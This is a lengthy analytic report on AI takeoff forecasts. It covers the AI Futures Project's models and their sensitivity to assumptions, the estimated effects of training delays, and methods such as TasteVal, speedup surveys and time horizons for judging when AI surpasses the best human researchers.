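The times for these doublings form a geometric series that sums to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon by then, wherever it starts. Even if AI in 2025 had been able to do only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still have passed every possible threshold for a superhuman coder within the same 45 months.

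A curve that goes to infinity can be a reasonable approximation over a few years. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of any length, its time horizon must become infinite. But the original simulations treated the 10 percent as exact, which left out the most important uncertainty on this curve. A later version of the simulations let that figure vary.

The December 2025 model kept a similar parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. In February 2026, METR pointed out that changing this parameter could move the date of the AC from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. Its median date for automating 99 percent of AI research is in 2032, and that date is much less sensitive to the model's inputs. A β of 0.9 moves it only to 2034. The date falls after 2036 only if β is high and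 AI takes over research tasks slowly as it improves.

That is fairly good evidence that the forecast for automating research doesn't depend on the details of one complicated model, although METR took many of its parameter values from educated guesses and other forecasters' models. METR's model can't be used to check the takeoff forecast in the same way, because it leaves out research taste. Nobody has yet shown that a much simpler model gives similar dates for SIAR or ASI.

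The coding-uplift method that Lifland and colleagues added in August 2026 is less sensitive to the threshold. In Kokotajlo's simple version, raising the threshold from a 20-fold speedup to the full model's 32-fold delays the AC by less than four months. The speedup's growth rate matters more. If the speedup minus 1 doubled every seven months instead of every five, the AC would arrive eight or nine months later.

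The project's own revisions show how much depends on modeling choices. With median inputs, its date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project attributes the five years as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
| New estimates for various inputs | About 1 year |
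| Slower growth in compute and human labor | About 1 year |
| Treating experiment compute as an input to research | About 1 year |

Some of the two-year change came from fixing an error in how the old model interpolated the speedup between current AI and the superhuman coder. The project said better modeling had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. Kokotajlo expected the same for takeoff, where he thought disputes about how to build the model mattered more than evidence about the value of any one input.

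### What the evidence so far can test

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. In the scenario, takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes place during 2027. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75 percent, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

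By another measure, events are ahead of the scenario: in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The two comparisons can both be right, since benchmark scores and AI's contribution to research needn't rise together. But stretching the whole scenario by one factor assumes that progress after full automation will fall behind the scenario by the same proportion as progress before it, and neither comparison tests that.

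Tadepalli makes a similar objection to forecasting top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) from evidence of faster progress at Anthropic. People who expect a long takeoff often accept that AI will automate AI research, but expect a delay afterward, for example because data are hard to collect in other fields. Faster AI research would bring forward the SAR and the start of any such delay, but it doesn't show that they're wrong to expect one.

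In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) uses a model to estimate one possible delay. The model splits research taste into two skills. One is getting small experiments to predict what will work at a larger scale, which an AI can practice because it eventually sees the large-scale result. The other is making sure that a better score reflects a real improvement, which is harder to train because checking this takes experience outside the company.

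In the base case, each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves the AI's skill at predicting large-scale results by 3 standard deviations (SDs) and its skill at recognizing real improvements by 0.5 SDs, and TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If both skills improve by 3 SDs, it arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median. Making half of research taste improve one-sixth as fast therefore delays TED-AI by 20 months. That is a large effect for one assumption, but it doesn't make a fast takeoff last decades.

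### What the estimates imply for policy

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about takeoff speed. Even people who aren't very worried often now expect human-level AI within ten years, but they expect it to take much longer to transform the physical world. Cotra suggests measuring these expectations directly with a question. If AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028, how many years of progress at the old pace would fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make each year? Two people can give very different answers even if they agree on the date of every milestone in AI research.

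Takeoff models are already part of the debate over how to slow AI development. On November 30, 2026, Amodei published an essay revealing that Anthropic had delayed a training run (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) used a takeoff model to estimate the effect of delaying pretraining by six weeks if other research continued. The median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive 2 to 3 days later, though Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this effect.

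The effect is so small presumably because the company keeps finding better algorithms while it waits and can use them when training begins. By the same modeling, Anthropic would gain more time by waiting before using each new model for research. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months.

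That ranking could change with different estimates. A waiting period works by keeping a company's newest AI out of its research, so it achieves little if that AI barely speeds research up. If progress depended mainly on larger training runs, postponing one by six weeks could delay the company by nearly six weeks.

The value of a delay also depends on how long takeoff would otherwise last. Two extra months would add a lot to the 3.5 months that the 2025 medians give for the step from SAR to SIAR, but would hardly matter if the step took six years. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. If takeoff is as fast as he expects, neither the training delay nor the proposed waiting period would provide nearly that much time.

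## Recognizing when AI has passed the best human researchers

A company that promised to slow down when its AI reached a milestone would have to know when that had happened. While the AI is worse than the company's staff, the staff can compare its work with their own. That gets harder as the AI approaches the level of the best researchers.

These milestones are hard to recognize partly because they describe situations nobody will create. No company will dismiss all its engineers to find out whether its AI is an automated coder (AC), so people have to judge from indirect evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined models that Anthropic had in mid-July. Even with extensive access to internal data and almost four months of hindsight, the reviewers could only call it "plausible" that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning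 threshold for automated research.

People may also be poor judges of work that is better than their own. A chess player who keeps losing knows the opponent is stronger, but a researcher comparing two proposals may prefer the worse one.

Finally, human comparisons are expensive and slow. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports 71 attempts by 61 experts at seven AI research tasks, with eight hours for each attempt. That is 568 hours of skilled work to compare performance over a single working day. The same number of attempts at a year-long project would take 71 years of work.

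### Asking people which ideas are better

Early studies compared research ideas from AI and human experts before anyone had tried them. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had researchers in natural language processing review ideas without knowing which came from AI, and the reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel. The next year, other researchers carried out some of the ideas, and the ratings then fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

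*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models and human experts could predict which of two ideas for the same problem would do better on a set of benchmarks. In natural language processing, a model trained for the task was right 64 percent of the time and human experts 49 percent, about the same as chance. Because the experts did so poorly, beating them is weak evidence of superhuman research taste. They might have done better in their own specialties, with time to try things out.

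Those models are long out of date, but newer tests have a related problem. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, from August 2026, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, labeled with the preferences of experienced researchers. Other researchers agree with the labels about 77 percent of the time, and Anthropic's model Fable 5 agrees 60 percent.

This test could not identify an AI with better judgment than the researchers. Suppose the labels are correct for 70 percent of pairs. An AI that always recognized the better proposal would score 70 percent and look worse than a typical researcher. A score of 60 percent probably means that Fable 5 is behind the researchers, but a score near 77 percent would be hard to interpret.

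In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI with whole research communities. They gave six models the literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how closely the proposals matched what the same communities published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. An AI with much better ideas than the community would also score badly on this test, because nobody would have published those ideas yet.

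Anthropic has also compared AI with researchers during real projects. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that the next step Opus 4.7 proposed was judged better than the researcher's own in 50 percent of cases, and that Mythos reached 60 percent. This comparison is closer to everyday research than rating proposals is. But a win rate doesn't measure the size of the lead. An AI that was slightly better in six of ten cases and disastrously worse in the other four would also score 60 percent.

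AI did worse when it had to decide what was worth studying. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor judgment by METR's staff probably doesn't explain the first result, since a researcher far better than them should have been able to design at least one evaluation they could use.

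Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. If AI research is similar, an AI could surpass the best researchers at designing experiments well before it could replace them at setting a research agenda.

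### Letting the experiments decide

Running the experiments removes the need for a human judge. P-Zero Research did this in the full version of the study whose early results influenced the AI Futures Project's August forecasts. Sherburn's TasteVal has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and separates research taste from coding:

1. The AI being tested acts as the researcher. It reads the problem and describes an experiment in words.
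2. A second AI, which is the same in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment on one H100 chip and reports the result without interpreting it.
3. The researcher decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of chip time.
4. Human experts do the same tasks with the same coding AI and the same budget.

P-Zero recruited 24 experts, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Its main measure is how much less chip time the AI needs. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that the AI reaches with 20, the AI's compute multiplier is 2. This multiplier measures what takeoff models call research taste, at least in designing experiments and learning from them.

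| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final result, relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The preliminary result that Opus 5 was level with human experts has held up. The 95 percent interval for Opus 5 runs from 0.69 to 2.33, so the model could be somewhat worse or better than the experts. The interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.15 to 4.37, which puts it above them. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human run.

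Opus 5.5's lead looks quite different in the two columns. It needed less than half the chip time to match the experts, but its final results were only 14 percent better. The likely reason is diminishing returns. If an expert improves very little between hour 17 and hour 40, an AI that is slightly ahead can match the expert's final score at hour 17. The compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the final result has doubled about every 15 months over the whole period. Takeoff models use the compute multiplier, but the final result is more relevant to whether AI is finding things that experts can't.

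AI research mostly hasn't been original so far. P-Zero had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Many combined published methods in a new way and some modified an existing one, but none contained a newly invented component. None of the human submissions did either, so the test doesn't show that AI is less inventive than people. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and compute for anyone to invent much.

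The tasks also have clear scores, which real research often lacks. When P-Zero hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The comparison is unfair to the AI because the experts knew how their work would be scored. With so few tasks, the drop could also be chance. The transcripts contain clearer evidence of a weakness. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

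P-Zero also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The simplest method, guessing that the next score will equal the last, has an average error of 0.61 relative to the usual change between experiments. Random variation in training and scoring makes an average error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' error is about halfway between these two values, and on the current trend they would close 90 percent of the gap in October 2030. P-Zero didn't test people on this task, so it isn't known whether or when AI passed them. But the 0.21 limit is useful for judging claims about superintelligence, because it applies to any AI.

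When TasteVal's recent trend is put into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's other inputs, the share of simulations in which taste alone produces accelerating progress rises from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date of artificial superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Both changes assume that AI improves as fast at choosing problems as it does at designing experiments. The results from METR and political science give some reason to doubt that assumption.

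### Measuring how much faster people work

Another approach is to estimate how much AI speeds up the people who use it. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported a coding speedup of 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. That is far below the speedup of 20 or 32 times that the AI Futures Project associates with an AC.

The two surveys aren't quite comparable. The first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, the wording and framing of its questions, and people's difficulty in estimating their own speedup.

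Controlled trials don't rely on self-reports. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower. A second trial began that August with newer tools and found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. But METR (2026) considers the second result unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do some of their work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so the trial likely underestimated the speedup.

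The survey and the trial therefore probably err in opposite directions, and the difference matters for forecasts. If the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates, a speedup of 4 in April 2026 would grow to 20 by May 2027. A speedup of 1.2 in April 2026 would reach 20 in about January 2029.

Nobody could confirm a 20- or 32-fold speedup with a trial of this kind. At 32-fold, a month of work with AI would take more than two and a half years without it. Few people would join the group that had to work without AI, and the AI being tested would be obsolete by the time they finished.

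A company can count its output instead. Kwa, who works at METR, tried to infer the speedup of Anthropic's researchers from how much more code they produce. If they used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code still required the same amount of that work, instant coding could only double their output. A larger increase would imply that the other work had sped up too, or that people were writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. A commenter described the second case at another company, where easier coding let the staff test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

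The most direct measure is how quickly the AI itself improves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the figure is 1.4.

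Such an index measures the results of research, so it doesn't depend on how productive people feel. But it can't separate AI's contribution from that of more chips or staff, so METR had to guess AI's share of the acceleration.

Outsiders also have much less evidence than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that there had been a single jump with Mythos and no lasting acceleration. The unreleased models rule that out. Even well-informed people were surprised. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If a company built a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and didn't announce it, the public might not find out for months.

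One can also check whether events are following a detailed forecast. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Some of these measures, such as benchmark scores, are simple to check, but others depend on the same disputed speedups. Lifland told AXRP that, in the scenario, AI made software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. AI's contribution seemed to lag in the grading partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

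This kind of grading is better at testing predictions of progress toward a milestone than at identifying when the milestone has been reached. A scenario can predict benchmark scores correctly for two years and still be wrong about how good an AI with those scores is at research.

### Measuring how much AI does, and for how long

In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from this trend that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

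The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. It also measures who leads a project, not how well they lead it. A company might let AI lead work because it is cheap and fast, even if its best researchers would have made better choices. So the share could reach 100 percent before AI was a SAR, and it can't rise further after that.

Time horizons measure the length of the tasks AI can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates an AI's chance of success to that length. The time horizon is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. Because length is measured in human time, an AI with a horizon of 8 hours may take only minutes to finish a task that takes an expert 8 hours.

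*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours. In coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR had tested.

Horizons get harder to measure as they grow. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, in early 2026, was about 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours because few of the tasks were that long. Longer tasks would help for a while, but if someone started a year-long task today as a human baseline, horizons would grow about tenfold at the current rate before that person finished.

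METR's scale might not distinguish a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) from a SAR, because both might succeed at nearly every task that people can do. Tasks that no human could complete have no human length, so they don't fit on the scale.

### What the mathematical proofs can tell us

In mathematics, AI has solved problems that the best humans had tried and failed to solve. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

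This was a rapid change. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the evidence that May in *Automating AI Research*, the best example was much more modest. Mathematicians had used a Gemini model on about 700 of Erdős's problems and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. Clark concluded that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas.

An open problem is a good test because experts have already spent years failing to solve it, which provides a human baseline. Judges also don't need to be as good as the AI. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify, though brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

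It is harder to tell from a proof what kind of superiority produced it. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which is equivalent to about 440 working years. The proof may have required better mathematical judgment than any human has, or only a very large number of competent attempts. It can also be hard to establish where an idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

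Some AI research, like mathematics, produces answers that anyone can check. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make the training of a small language model run as fast as possible. Clark reports that the average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, and that a person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But on PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI can improve small models through further training, the best AI scored 25 to 28 percent that month, compared with a human score of 51 percent.

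The difference might come from the human comparison. It can't come from how clear the scores are, because both tests have clear scores. The first test compares AI with one person working for a day at most, and the second compares it with the finished work of professional teams at AI companies, so "better than humans" means very different things in the two tests.

Other parts of AI research are less like mathematics, because small experiments can mislead and researchers have to decide what to work on. First Proof is a set of research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. In discussing it, Anthropic (2026) stressed that most research consists of working out what the question is. The AI did not have to do this in the Erdős case, because Erdős had already posed the question.

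Clark doubts that this matters much for automating AI research. In Clark's view, most progress in the field comes from scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and only occasionally from an idea like the transformer. If so, an AI could become a SAR without being very original. Whether it could become a SIAR that way is less clear, since a researcher better than any human would presumably find some of the rare ideas sooner.

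### Telling a superintelligent researcher from a superhuman one

Tests based on staffing stop being useful at about the level of a SAR, because a company with either a SAR or a SIAR could manage without its human researchers. Research would be faster overall with a SIAR, but a company could also speed up research by running more copies of a SAR.

The difference between the milestones is in research taste, so the best evidence would be the AI's lead over top researchers on a fixed amount of compute. TasteVal measures roughly that. If the best researcher at a company has four times the taste of the median one, as Lifland estimates, then a SIAR needs 16 times the best researcher's taste. The multiplier that this implies on TasteVal depends on how good P-Zero's experts are:

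| Assumed level of the best expert on each task | Multiplier of a SAR | Multiplier of a SIAR | From Opus 5.5 to SIAR, doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's median researcher | 4 | 64 | 14 months | 5.6 years |
| The best of three typical company researchers | 2.7 | 44 | 13 months | 5 years |
| The company's top researcher | 1 | 16 | 8 months | 3.3 years |

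The middle row is probably the most realistic, since about three experts attempted each task. On that assumption, Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is slightly below the level of a SAR. These figures cover only experimental taste, but an AI also has to choose good problems and meet the coding requirement. The last two columns use TasteVal's doubling times since and before December 2025, and nobody knows which will hold above the human range.

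The present test couldn't measure a multiplier of 44. The AI would have to match an expert's 40-hour result in 55 minutes of chip time, but Opus 5.5's experiments take about 1.7 hours each on average, so the time would run out before its first experiment had finished.

Giving the humans more time would solve this. To test for a 16-fold lead over a top researcher, P-Zero could give the AI 40 hours of chip time and the researcher 640. If the researcher still couldn't catch up, the AI would have at least a SIAR's lead on that task. The median expert worked 67 hours on a 40-hour run, so at that rate a 640-hour run would take about 1,070 hours of work, or half a working year. At P-Zero's rate of $119 an hour, one attempt would cost roughly $130,000. An AI company could easily afford that, but it would have to wait about six months for the result.

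Comparing each AI with an earlier one is faster. P-Zero already measures its newest models against Opus 5.0 and converts the result into human terms. A series of such comparisons could measure AIs far above the best human, much as ratings do for chess programs. But each comparison adds some error, and P-Zero found that the ratio between two reference points could vary up to ninefold from task to task.

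Either method requires knowing how much better the top researcher is than the median, and current estimates come mostly from small surveys. A company could measure this gap by giving the same tasks to many of its researchers. Having thirty researchers attempt all eight TasteVal tasks would cost about $2.2 million at P-Zero's average cost per run. The results would show how widely taste varies and where the AI stands, measured in the unit that defines a SIAR.

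The company could also compare the AI with the best researchers on questions where they disagree. Each could record their predictions before an experiment, and the company could then run the experiments on which the predictions differ most, so nobody would have to judge whose reasoning was better. An AI that only equaled the best researcher would be right in about half of those cases, while a SIAR should be right in nearly all of them, except where chance decides the result.
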